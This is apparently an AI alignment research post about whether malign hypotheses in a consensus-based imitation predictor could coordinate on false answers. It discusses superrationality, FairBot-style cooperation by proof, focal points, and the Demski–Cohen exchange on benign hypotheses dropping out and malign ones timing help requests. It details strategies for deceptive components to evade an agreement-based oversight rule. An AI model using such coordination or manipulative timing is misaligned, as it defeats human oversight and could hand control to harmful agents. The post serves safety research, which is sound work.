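A deadline has a similar effect. Suppose all three members know that the predictor will make one last important prediction before the operators retire it. At that step, a holdout has no later opportunity to wait for, so predicting correctly is worth 0 in every row. A joint error is worth 1/3, and erring can't leave a member worse off. Before the last step, they lose nothing by waiting. So three purely selfish members could all predict correctly until the deadline and then all err, without trusting each other, provided they know when the deadline is and choose the same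 false answer.

Malign hypotheses that share goals have no reason to hold out, whether or not there is a deadline. If each values any other's success as its own, a joint false answer is worth 1 to all of them immediately, while holding out is worth at most 1 later.

Adding a benign member makes the holdout unnecessary. The benign member needs no reward to predict correctly, so the other three gain nothing from a joint error. A malign member that also dissents has little to gain, because the benign member stays in the set and can block its later plans.

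### Members that reason alike

The table treats the players' choices as independent. In a 1983 magazine column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that they aren't when the players are equally rational and know it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from his idea and applies it to civilisations that can never meet.

Oesterheld retells a simplified version of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while answering D gives the person who chose it $5. D pays each person more whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all choose C and only $5 if all choose D. Hofstadter reasoned that there is a rational answer and that all twenty will find it, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 all get the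 same result. Either everyone will then choose C or everyone will choose D, and C is better for them all. He called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

In the holdout game, the same reasoning rules out the outcome in which one member takes everything. Three members that are certain to choose alike can either all err and get 1/3 each or all wait and get nothing, so they all err.

Each member has to know that the others are rational in the same sense and face the same choice. The participants learn this from the letter, but the inhabitants of a simulated universe would have to infer it from general ideas about what kinds of minds evolve. The inference may be unreliable, but it needs little computation. It also adds no description length if the inhabitants arrive at superrationality by themselves, just as they arrive at the plan to deceive the predictor in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.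 michaelcohen's argument from length therefore applies only to cooperation that someone has to write into the program.

#### Objections to acting on correlations

Many decision theorists reject the whole argument. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its action, and a member's choice has no effect in another universe. Given the table, a member that follows this theory holds out. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and only about 20 percent gave the other answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the causal answer. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing, but coordination depends on what the members believe, and one member that follows the theory is enough to stop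 the plan.

Causal decision theorists sometimes commit themselves in advance. If such an agent were going to be copied tonight and its copies made to play the donation game tomorrow, it would commit today to cooperating, because that would cause every copy to cooperate. Oesterheld notes that this doesn't extend to agents elsewhere that aren't later copied from it. Civilisations in separate programs have no common past in which one could have committed the others.

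The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s to assuming that opponents think as you do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which he compares players who assume this to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore thought rational players should be able to exploit bad play. A member of the agreement set could likewise exploit another member that errs on principle.

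Another objection is that correlations can mislead. Suppose a gene makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Gum-chewers die far more often, but anyone who gave up gum for that reason would only lose the protection. Oesterheld answers that the gene is a common cause, whereas two agents with similar ways of deciding are linked by logic, like two calculators given the same sum. Several decision theories recommend both cooperating in Hofstadter's game and chewing the gum. Civilisations in separate simulated universes can be linked only by logic, which avoids the gum problem but makes the strength of the link hard to judge. Oesterheld doubts that there is a simple way to determine such correlations.

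A member might also hope to be the only one that doesn't cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy for everyone is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the reasons that lead Dennis to this policy would lead another player, Dana, to exempt herself. A member whose reasoning matches the others' therefore can't plan to be the only holdout. This argument doesn't apply to a member whose reasoning differs. Oesterheld accepts that it would be fruitless to try to cooperate in this way with people who make fun of superrationality.

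#### Knowing too much about the others

Members of a group can do worse when they have better information about each other. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to post a card marked C when a postal worker with an excellent record of forecasting the game tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D. Her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so she switches to D. Afterwards she learns that the worker had told everyone much the same thing. She would have switched even if the worker had forecast that all the others would choose C.

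Agents that could simulate the rest of the agreement set would be in her position. They would hold out whatever they found, either to take everything if the others were going to err or to avoid being eliminated if the others were not. Oesterheld's remedy is updatelessness, which means deciding as one would have committed to decide before learning the forecast. If all the members followed this policy, they could know each other's plans and still go through with the joint answer. But they would then need to share an unusual view about how to treat evidence, as well as a belief in superrationality.

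### Weak correlations and a plan that needs everyone

Oesterheld doesn't think that real agents will often be as closely correlated as Hofstadter's players. His argument about distant civilisations still works with weaker correlations because there are so many civilisations. Suppose that 99.99 percent of all agents ignore superrationality, but that the rest include a billion whose chance of cooperating is one percentage point higher if you cooperate. You can then expect 10 million more agents to cooperate if you do than if you don't. The agents who ignore superrationality benefit without contributing, but they don't stop the others from doing good.

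This works because each contribution is useful by itself. Oesterheld warns that a plan is risky if one player's contribution is useful only when others make theirs, and that a perfect plan may be catastrophic if someone fails to follow it. Under an agreement rule, every joint false answer is such a plan. Suppose you are one of 20 malign members, and each of the other 19 would independently give the false answer with probability 0.50 if you answer truthfully and 0.51 if you give the false answer. Giving the false answer raises the expected number of others who give it by 0.19, but it raises the chance that all 19 do so only from about 2 in a million to about 3 in a million. Even if each of them would join you with probability 0.95, the attempt would succeed only about 38 percent of the time.

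In the three-member game, the correlation has to be moderately strong even for members that accept this way of reasoning. Let *r* be the probability that the other two think exactly as this member does and so make the same choice. Otherwise, let each of them err with probability 1/2. To make the case for erring as favourable as possible, count waiting as worth nothing unless it leaves this member as the sole survivor. Then

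erring is worth *r*/3 + (1 − *r*)/12

predicting correctly is worth (1 − *r*)/4

Erring is better if *r* is above 1/3. Two civilisations that arose under different physical laws would each have to believe there is more than a 1/3 chance that the other reasons the same way about this question. The required probability is higher if waiting has any value of its own.

Correlating decisions takes less computation than simulating the other members, and it doesn't lengthen the program if the agents discover the approach themselves. The members still need a justified estimate of *r*. They could get one by studying how minds evolve across many possible universes, but a general tendency among minds to accept superrationality would be weak evidence about the last few doubters, who matter most under a unanimity rule.

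### Programs that read one another's code

In the work on conditional cooperation that michaelcohen alluded to, players inspect each other directly instead of guessing how similar they are. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium* analyses games in which two players each submit a program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

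Barasz and colleagues use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. They recount that Tennenholtz and two earlier authors all described it. If both players use CliqueBot, neither gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect too. However, CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy's code would make the other copy defect.

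A three-member version for the agreement set would err only if both other members had code identical to its own. But hypotheses with identical code are the same hypothesis, so they can't be separate members. The rule could ignore padding and compare only the part that matters, such as the simulated physics. It would then match other versions of the same civilisation, but these share goals, so they already have no reason to betray each other. It still wouldn't help different civilisations coordinate. Someone could add a list of other civilisations to accept, but Barasz and colleagues consider that brittle, and every entry that the program has to spell out would make it longer.

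#### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognise a willing partner even if its code looked quite different from their own. Their simplest one, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

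When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for a proof about the other, and it seems that they could just as well both defect. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, settles the matter. It concerns systems at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots goes as follows:

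1. Let *A* say that the first FairBot cooperates, and *B* that the second one does.
2. If *A* has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true. If *B* has a proof, *A* is true for the same reason.
3. Therefore, if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*". Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

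*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium, again on the assumption that the proof system is sound. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, can even use different proof systems.

The same argument works in the holdout game. Suppose that each of three members errs if and only if it can prove that the other two will give the same false answer. If there is a proof that all three err in this way, then each has the proof it needs, so all three do err. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. No member errs unless the others do, so none can gain by betraying them.

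This answers michaelcohen's objection that cooperators would have to cooperate indiscriminately, but it doesn't establish Hubinger's expectation that cooperators would outcompete defectors. If one member is a defector that always predicts correctly while other members remain, the proof doesn't exist, so the other two also predict correctly. All three then make the same predictions, and their relative weights don't change. Bayes' rule does eliminate naive cooperators that err without checking, but the careful ones wait indefinitely alongside the defector.

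Cleverer members might be less willing to cooperate with the naive ones. Barasz and colleagues prefer another program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend this exploitation by arguing that people don't feel obliged to spread a cold virus in return for its not making them sicker. If two members of the agreement set were going to err regardless, a PrudentBot in the set would hold out against them and take the whole prize.

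#### What inspection would cost

Hypotheses in a predictor have an advantage over human strangers because anyone who knows the predictor's programming language can list the programs in its prior, so no civilisation can keep its source code secret. But it is hard to learn from that code what a civilisation will do. Unlike FairBot's code, which contains its decision rule, the code of a simulated universe specifies some physical laws, and the inhabitants decide about the eleventh invoice only after billions of years of simulated history. To prove what they will decide, another civilisation would have to reason through that history or find a shortcut. The inhabitants could commit themselves to a simple published rule such as FairBot's, but other civilisations would still need to find it.

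The members would also have to work out which other hypotheses are in the agreement set. Membership depends on the posterior weights, so they would have to repeat much of the predictor's work with less computing power than the predictor uses. michaelcohen points out that the imitator makes observations only when it asks for help, so a model can tell when the requests happen. The model can then infer that a program in the set disagreed, but not which one or what that program would do next time.

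If the members all try to simulate one another directly, the result is an infinite regress, which is why Barasz and colleagues turned to proofs. Blind search for a proof is hopeless, because a proof 300 bits long is one of about 10^90 strings of that length. Intelligent agents would search more cleverly, but Barasz and colleagues mention the "intractably long computations" that even the finite versions of their programs might need. They say their results show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. A limit on the hypotheses' running time would make cooperation even harder.

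If evolved agents discover the logic for themselves, it adds nothing to the length of their program. Otherwise, the hypothesis has to include a proof checker and a description of the other members, which would take far more than 20 bits. So cooperation by proof adds little description length only if the agents first do an enormous amount of computation, and a predictor that favours both short and fast programs penalises it either way.

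### Choosing the same false answer

Even malign hypotheses that are willing to cooperate need to pick the same false answer. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other finite games turn those games into coordination or bargaining problems, but they don't show how to solve them. If the only false answer one hypothesis will give is to approve the transfer, and the only one another will give is to pay it in instalments, neither can find the proof it needs that the other will give the same answer.

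Hypotheses that can't communicate might coordinate through what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who have lost each other might both go to the railway station. If three members choose at random among 1,000 equally good false emails, the chance that they all match is one in a million, but they will always match if they all choose the email that comes first in the same obvious order.

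The friends share a city and a culture. Members from different universes have less in common, but they all have the predictor's programming language and the history of observations, because they had to reproduce that history to keep their weight. They could use these to find the shortest false answer, or the first false answer in the predictor's ordering. This takes little computation and no extra description length for agents that think of it. But there may be several obvious rules. If 20 members each picked independently among three equally obvious rules, the chance that they would all pick the same one would be about one in a billion.

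Hypotheses that reason identically could settle on a joint false answer more easily than on a plan to err at different moments. A joint false answer requires them all to do the same thing, so identical reasoning about the same list of options would lead them to the same choice. A plan to err at different moments is harder because they have to take different roles. The same difficulty arises in a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, in which 20 people may each send in their name, and if exactly five do so, those five receive a billion dollars each. If all 20 reason identically, they can't decide which five should reply. The best they can do is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time.

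#### Dividing the gains

The hypotheses are unlikely to be in identical situations, though. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and have different tastes. They can post slices to one another but can't communicate. Infinitely many redistributions would make all three better off, and the players can't tell which one their own choice is evidence for. He proposes that each player maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's preferences, but they then have to agree on the weights. Scaling each player's preferences from 0 to 1 can leave some players worse off than with no compromise, and he leaves the correct method to further research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on this kind of cooperation lists later papers on asymmetric cases, but says the subject is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

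The members of an agreement set might hold a lottery instead of dividing the payoff. They could use some feature of the shared history as the random draw, and all give the false answer that suits the winner. In the three-member game, each would have a one-third chance of taking everything, so its expected payoff would be 1/3, the same as from an equal share.

But the losers have to keep the bargain after the draw. Oesterheld describes two agents who will share a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Each prefers a different flavour, and each can either take some cake or send the other a 20 percent larger amount. Before they know the flavour, both gain by agreeing that all the cake will go to whoever likes it more. Once they learn that it is vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to back out. Oesterheld recommends that they commit to the agreement before they learn the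 flavour.

The losing members of the set would have a stronger reason to back out. Going through with the plan would give a stranger control of the world. A loser that predicted correctly instead would stop the stranger, eliminate every hypothesis that erred, and maybe end up in sole control. The lottery would work only if every loser kept to a bargain that it never communicated to anyone and that nobody can enforce.

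## Whether an honest hypothesis stays in the agreement set

Malign hypotheses need to solve these bargaining problems only if no honest hypothesis is left in the agreement set to contradict them. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true hypothesis very probably stays in the set if it was in the prior. Their proof doesn't cover a predictor whose hypotheses are all at least slightly wrong, which likely describes any predictor built in practice. At best, such a predictor has a benign hypothesis that is wrong about some things, and malign rivals that are wrong about other things may overtake it.

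### Ted, Jerry and the butter

Demski's third objection to the consensus algorithm in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* is that an honest hypothesis may not stay in the agreement set. He says the algorithm assumes a strong form of realizability, because the true hypothesis has to be among the top hundred (or whatever number the designer picks), not just somewhere in the prior. It is sure to stay there only if malign hypotheses never guess better than it does. Demski finds that unrealistic because the world is too complex for any realistic hypothesis to have all the answers.

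He doesn't think having only one person to predict helps an imitator much. Even if his own behaviour were deterministic, an exact copy of his brain would be one candidate among a huge number. As a deliberately low estimate, he counts 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different configurations each, which gives 10^100 candidates. If the prior weighted them equally, the exact copy would start with a weight of 10^−100, and the threshold α would have to be even lower.

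Cohen replied that he didn't understand what "out-guess" meant, so Demski described an imitator learning to predict a woman called Sally. She has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other small things, and no opinion can be inferred from the others. After a while, the top hundred hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each contains a different lucky guess. A benign hypothesis, Ted, is right about flowers. A malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a huge part of Sally's life. Ted may adapt fairly quickly, but by then it has lost so much weight that it has dropped out of the top hundred. Those hypotheses are now all malign and can coordinate on a false answer. If flowers had come up instead, Ted would still be in the top hundred.

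How much weight Ted loses over butter depends on how fast it learns. Suppose the two start with equal weight, and whenever butter comes up, Jerry gives Sally's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and Ted gives it 0.5. Each such choice multiplies the odds in Jerry's favour by 1.8. If Ted never learns, its weight falls below a billionth of the total after 36 choices. If Ted predicts as well as Jerry after the first five choices, its weight stays at about 1/19 of Jerry's. That loss wouldn't remove Ted from a set with a threshold of one in a billion, but it could easily remove Ted from a list of the top hundred hypotheses.

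### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Ted could be unlucky in this way even if it were no worse than Jerry overall. For example, a predictor might have only two hypotheses about a fair coin, which start with equal weight. One gives heads a probability of 0.4 on every flip and the other gives it 0.6, so they are equally wrong. (Like the numbers for Ted and Jerry, this example isn't Demski's.)

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by ln 1.5, or about 0.405, with equal probability. This is a random walk, and after *n* flips its typical distance from zero (the standard deviation) is

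0.405 × √*n*

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

| Flips | Typical surplus of heads or tails | Typical gap | Odds at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 nats | 58 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 nats | About 370,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 41 nats | About 4 × 10^17 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 405 nats | About 10^176 to 1 |

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 5,050 times and tails 4,950 times, which is an ordinary result. The predictor then puts almost all of the combined probability of the 0.6 and 0.4 hypotheses on the 0.6 hypothesis, although both are equally wrong about the coin. With a threshold of 10^−9, a surplus of 52 heads or tails excludes one of the two. This first happens after 2,704 flips on average, and at the 10,000th flip the chance that one of them is below the threshold is about 61 percent.

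The guarantee for the true hypothesis doesn't extend to wrong ones, because the inverse of a wrong hypothesis's weight can rise in expectation. Each heads multiplies the odds against the 0.6 hypothesis by two thirds, and each tails multiplies them by 1.5. If the coin landed heads 60 percent of the time, these odds would stay the same on average. With a fair coin, they grow by about 8 percent per flip on average. By symmetry, the same is true of the 0.4 hypothesis, so the expected inverse weights of both hypotheses rise at once.

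If the predictor saw every coin flip, luck would eventually bring the excluded hypothesis back. Demski mentions this kind of endless oscillation as a classic criticism of Bayesian methods. But the imitator of Cohen and colleagues observes the demonstrator only when it asks for help. Suppose the coin flips are the demonstrator's actions. While both hypotheses are in the set, the lowest probability assigned to each outcome is 0.4. These add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the remaining one time in five. Once one hypothesis drops out, no disagreement is left and the imitator never asks again. The weights then stop changing, which makes the exclusion permanent. If the remaining hypothesis is malign, the set contains no other hypothesis that could stop it from giving a false answer.

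### What statisticians know about wrong models

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its parameter values matches the process that generates the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens to the posterior in such cases. Under standard technical conditions, it settles on the parameter value closest to the truth as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a hypothesis's average extra logarithmic loss compared with the truth. Data gradually reduce the influence of a bad prior, but Jewson notes that more data generally don't fix a misspecified model.

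A small difference in accuracy therefore matters more to the agreement rule the longer the predictor runs. Suppose the benign hypothesis still gives heads a probability of 0.4, while the malign one gives it 0.59 instead of 0.6. The malign one then gains about 0.004 nats per flip on average. That adds up to 39 nats after 10,000 flips, about as much as ordinary luck, and to over 3,900 nats after a million, roughly ten times what luck could typically make up. By then the benign hypothesis is out of the set for any practical threshold, because the malign one is closer to the truth by one percentage point.

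A neuroscience study, *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, shows the same effect with more than two models. The researchers inferred which model had produced a wiring diagram of nerve cells, but left the correct model out of the candidates. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, apparently those most similar to the missing one. Malign hypotheses that imitate the truth until they have a reason not to would do well in such a comparison.

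A large posterior weight is also weak evidence that a hypothesis is any good. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an example in which one hypothesis fixes the success rate at some value and the other holds that the rate is lower, with all lower values equally likely. After *n* successes in a row, the odds are *n* + 1 to 1 in favour of the first. If the fixed value is 1 percent and all 99 trials have been successes, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, even though it fits the data terribly.

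The posterior may not even settle on the closest model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; a different version appeared in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen tested simple linear regression on data with uneven noise, although the standard model assumes that the noise has the same spread everywhere. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on models with more and more dimensions instead of settling down.

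#### Slower learning as a remedy

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises each probability in Bayes' rule to a power called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and at lower rates each observation moves the weights less. Their method, SafeBayes, estimates the rate from the data and tends to give a small one when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They call the results on their data quite encouraging. Jewson describes several other ways to set the rate, mostly aimed at making the posterior less overconfident.

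In the coin example, a learning rate of 0.1 would make each step of the random walk a tenth as long. One hypothesis would first fall below a billionth after about 262,000 flips on average, instead of 2,704. So a fixed rate makes the exclusion take about a hundred times as long but doesn't prevent it.

A lower learning rate would also make the predictor slower to reduce the weight of a malign hypothesis after a treacherous prediction. When the clerk declines the suspicious transfer, the odds of the true hypothesis against the malign one normally improve by a factor of 99. At a rate of 0.1 they improve by a factor of about 1.6, so it would take ten such refusals to improve the odds by a factor of 99.

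Jewson also discusses replacing the logarithmic score with one that penalizes very bad predictions less. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a hypothesis can lose almost all its weight after a single event to which it gave almost no probability. A score with a limit would protect Ted from one bizarre act of Sally's. But it would also protect a malign hypothesis that has just failed in its one attempt, because that too is a single very bad prediction. Bayes' rule can't treat the two cases differently, because it uses only the probabilities.

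### A benign counterpart for every malign hypothesis

Cohen's main answer to the Sally example is that missing information should affect malign and benign hypotheses alike. If realistic hypotheses include most but not all facts about Sally, there should be a malign one and a benign one that include the facts about butter but not flowers, and another such pair that include those about flowers but not butter. When butter becomes important, the benign butter hypothesis gains weight along with Jerry. On this view, losing Ted is harmless, and the only remaining question is how much weight benign hypotheses have relative to malign ones.

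If the counterparts exist, the argument is strong. Suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations of knowledge about Sally, and that for each one, a benign hypothesis has at least a millionth as much prior weight as all the malign hypotheses with the same knowledge together. Suppose also that no other hypotheses matter. Hypotheses with the same knowledge make the same predictions, so these ratios stay fixed, until a malign one errs on purpose. At any moment, the heaviest combination has at least a thousandth of the total weight, so its benign hypothesis has about a billionth or more. A threshold of 10^−10 therefore always keeps at least one benign hypothesis in the set, regardless of luck.

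SoerenMind, another commenter under Demski's post, pointed out that it would be enough to have some safe hypothesis available for each input the predictor actually receives. This is a much weaker requirement than having one hypothesis that is safe for every input.

The counterpart of the heaviest malign hypothesis is also the right benign hypothesis to have in the set. Jerry can give a deliberately false answer only when it has the information to give the true one. A benign hypothesis with the same information would give the true answer, and the disagreement would force a help request. An unrelated benign hypothesis might be mistaken about that question and agree with Jerry.

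Cohen acknowledged that all this assumes an exhaustive search through reasonable models. A more efficient way to generate hypotheses might find Jerry and miss the benign version, and he didn't claim to have a method that reliably finds both. He also doubted that anyone could in practice compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. Even an exhaustive search wouldn't guarantee a ratio of one in a million. If Christiano is right that the honest part of a malign program can take more bits to write down than the whole program, a gap of 100 bits would make the ratio about 10^−30, and the threshold would have to fall to match.

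Demski called this a new way of thinking about the problem and wasn't sure what to make of it. He had pictured a single good hypothesis that could be unlucky but never too unlucky. Without realizability, he saw no reason its rank should have a lower limit. He asked Cohen to spell out the argument from exhaustive search, but the exchange ended before Cohen did.

### The best model at the end of a finite life

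Cohen also objected to the idea of endless oscillation. A real predictor runs for a finite time, and one model will have the best record at the end. Recovering from a vanishingly small weight is hard, he argued, so that model's weight can never have fallen too low, and α only has to be small enough to include the model at its lowest weight.

How small α must be depends on how clearly one model is best. A model with a steady advantage seldom falls far behind, so the reply works well in that case. Neither coin hypothesis has such an advantage over the other. For a predictor that observes every flip, there is a 29 percent chance that the hypothesis ahead after 10,000 flips had less than a billionth of the weight at some earlier point. To reduce this chance to 0.1 percent, α would have to be about 10^−29, or about 10^−290 for a million flips.

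When the true hypothesis is in the prior, a suitable α works for any length of time. Otherwise, the designer has to know in advance how long the predictor will run, and the number of zeros after the decimal point in α grows with the square root of that time. Since the bound on help requests rises with the inverse cube of α, even the α needed for 10,000 flips would raise the bound by a factor of about 10^87.

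The model that ends best also has to be benign, because keeping it in the set throughout gives no protection if it is Jerry. Cohen spoke of the best realistic benign hypothesis, but whether that hypothesis stays close enough to the leading malign models again depends on the counterparts.

#### Combining what different models know

Cohen expected any generally intelligent learner that runs forever to keep producing new hypotheses. If one hypothesis explains Sally's relationship to butter and another explains her relationship to flowers, the learner can easily make a third that explains both. He therefore doubted that a fixed list of hypotheses over infinite time is a good model of advanced AI.

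In the coin example, a new hypothesis that averages the predictions of the two wrong ones gives heads its true probability of 0.5. Over 10,000 flips, it gains an average of about 204 nats on each of them. Even with a prior weight of only 10^−50, it would hold nearly all the weight by the end.

A hypothesis about people is harder to complete in this way than one about coins, because there may always be another topic like butter. The learner also has to get the knowledge about butter without the agents that come with it. If a benign hypothesis about butter is already on the list, combining it with Ted gives a benign hypothesis. If only Jerry contains that knowledge, a program that uses Ted for flowers and Jerry for butter is still under Jerry's control whenever butter comes up. Extracting the knowledge from Jerry without the agents is the same task as finding Jerry's benign counterpart. The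 learner could just as easily combine two malign hypotheses into a better-informed malign one.

### Whether an imitator has to model itself

Part of the disagreement was about whether the prior could contain the true hypothesis even in theory. Cohen had argued that it could, because an imitator has to model only a person and not its own computer. Demski asked whether Cohen was claiming that the computer has no causal influence over that person.

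Cohen answered that his theory concerns a "fair" demonstrator, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the operation of the computer. He said he hadn't solved the realizability problem and had only worked in a setting where it doesn't arise.

Some kinds of influence are harmless because each hypothesis receives the history of actions as input. If a clerk becomes stricter after the predictor approves a bad invoice, a hypothesis can predict this without knowing how the predictor made its choice. But if the clerk sees the current weights on a screen and changes his mind when they change, a hypothesis would have to compute the weights to predict him exactly. Those weights depend on the predictions of every hypothesis, including its own.

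Cohen thought that in practice the computer isn't among the most complex and important causes of what the demonstrator does, so it shouldn't be a great obstacle to finding a good model. That seems reasonable for most clerks, but a good model is still an approximation, and the guarantee applies only to a hypothesis that is exactly true. Demski preferred to reserve the name "theoretical solution" for methods such as logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction needs an unrealistic amount of computation, but it doesn't assume realizability.

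### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

Kosoy would change what counts as a hypothesis. In a comment under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Kosoy argued that some version of the consensus algorithm can control malign hypotheses as long as the prior is good enough, and hoped to get such a prior from infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy developed this theory with Alex Appel and described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a mathematical framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning.

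An ordinary hypothesis must give a definite probability to every possible event. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each plan by its worst expected result within the set. For example, a hypothesis might allow any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, even one that varies from flip to flip. This is true of the fair coin, though it doesn't specify the exact chance. A hypothesis about Sally could likewise predict what she does with flowers and leave butter entirely open. The prior then needs to contain only a true partial description of the world, and the agent aims to do at least as well as that description guarantees. A later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), covers an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

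A partial version of Ted would survive the butter episode better than the original because it would have made no predictions about butter that could fail, but its effect on an agreement rule is less clear. Suppose a designer adapted the rule of Cohen and colleagues by taking the lowest probability that any distribution in any member's set gives to an action. Partial Ted allows every possible choice about butter, so the lowest probability of each would be zero, and the predictor would ask for help whenever butter came up. This would block true answers about butter as well as false ones from malign hypotheses. To avoid this, the designer would have to let more specific hypotheses, which might include Jerry, overrule Ted on questions that Ted leaves open.

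Demski agreed that logical induction and infra-Bayesianism handle the realizability problem better than ordinary Bayesian methods. But he was wary of building an agreement rule on either, for reasons unrelated to realizability. He mainly worried that malign hypotheses would still have some control over when the predictor asks for help.

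## When a help request or a prediction changes the world

An honest hypothesis can stop a false answer by disagreeing with it, but it can't stop a help request. Any single member of the agreement set can trigger a request, so malign hypotheses partly control when the predictor calls the human. Demski considered this the decisive flaw of the consensus algorithm. A related problem is that when people act on predictions, several different predictions may each come true if made, and an honest hypothesis has no reason to object to a harmful one.

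### Choosing when to ask

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski describes how a malign hypothesis could do harm by forcing a request for help when the human is likely to answer badly, or when asking is itself dangerous. His example, which he calls silly, is a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. He thinks the problem extends beyond urgent tasks, because every request affects the outside world somehow, and a malign hypothesis needs only one moment when the interruption would set off a chain of events ending in catastrophe. It might also use requests to communicate with people or to manipulate the training process.

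Demski argues that a predictor could need to ask for help for longer than anyone can calculate, so developers can't count on keeping it in a safe setting, with a human always on duty, until it no longer needs to ask. If the hypotheses are programs up to a certain length, the best limit he can give on the learning time is the busy beaver function of that length. This is roughly the longest that a program of that length can run before stopping, and it grows faster than any function a computer can compute. A short program can wait that long before its first error, so a help request may come at any point in the future.

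Cohen's first answer is that a badly timed help request does no extra harm when the system is an imitator, because an imitator only does what the human would do if called on at that moment. Suppose a driver would crash if the car called on her now, and 99 of 100 hypotheses correctly predict what she would do. If the last hypothesis agrees with them, the car carries out the predicted action and crashes. If it disagrees, the car calls on the driver and she crashes it, so forcing the request achieves nothing.

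This defends the agreement rule but leaves the car worse off, and Cohen conceded that it makes the original problem "much worse". Demski asked whether the human would have to act as if she were driving forever, since a good driver might crash if the call came while she was sipping a drink. Cohen proposed giving her some warning. The demonstrators would sit in driving simulators, and the system would check a few steps ahead for likely disagreements and signal one of them to start driving. He thought that a driver with five seconds to get her bearings would crash only slightly more often than an ordinary driver. A small team could cover many cars, though there would be some false alarms.

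Demski doubted that this procedure could stop every malign hypothesis from exploiting it. He would withdraw the objection if the human acted all the time and a request only determined whether the system used the data, but then a human would always have to drive the car. Cohen added that driving probably doesn't require general intelligence, so it may not be an important case. Kosoy wouldn't use such a system in cars either, and sees it as a first stage that would help design a better system.

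Cohen's answer concerns the quality of the human's response. It doesn't cover other effects of asking, which his theorem rules out by assuming that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Kosoy pointed out in the thread under michaelcohen's post that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. (Agreement on outputs also doesn't address side effects of the computation itself.)

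Christiano asked whether many systems running at once could safely wait and defer to humans, or whether all the aligned ones might stop simultaneously. If thousands of copies of one predictor ran warehouses and power stations, the same malign hypothesis in every copy could make them all ask for help in the same minute. Kosoy would start with a single AI project and have it work out how to organise a world with many such systems.

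### How much one request can convey

In his other replies, Cohen argues that a malign hypothesis can accomplish little with a request. It errs once, loses its weight and can't send anything more. He asks Demski to imagine that a deeply wise agent arranged for a request at step 469,712. That number is 01110010101011010000 in 20-digit binary, so the timing of one request among the first 2^20 steps (about a million) carries 20 bits. Even someone who trusted the sender completely wouldn't know what to do with them. The request might instead mean "this moment is important, so go and run a program", but that person would still have to come up with the program.

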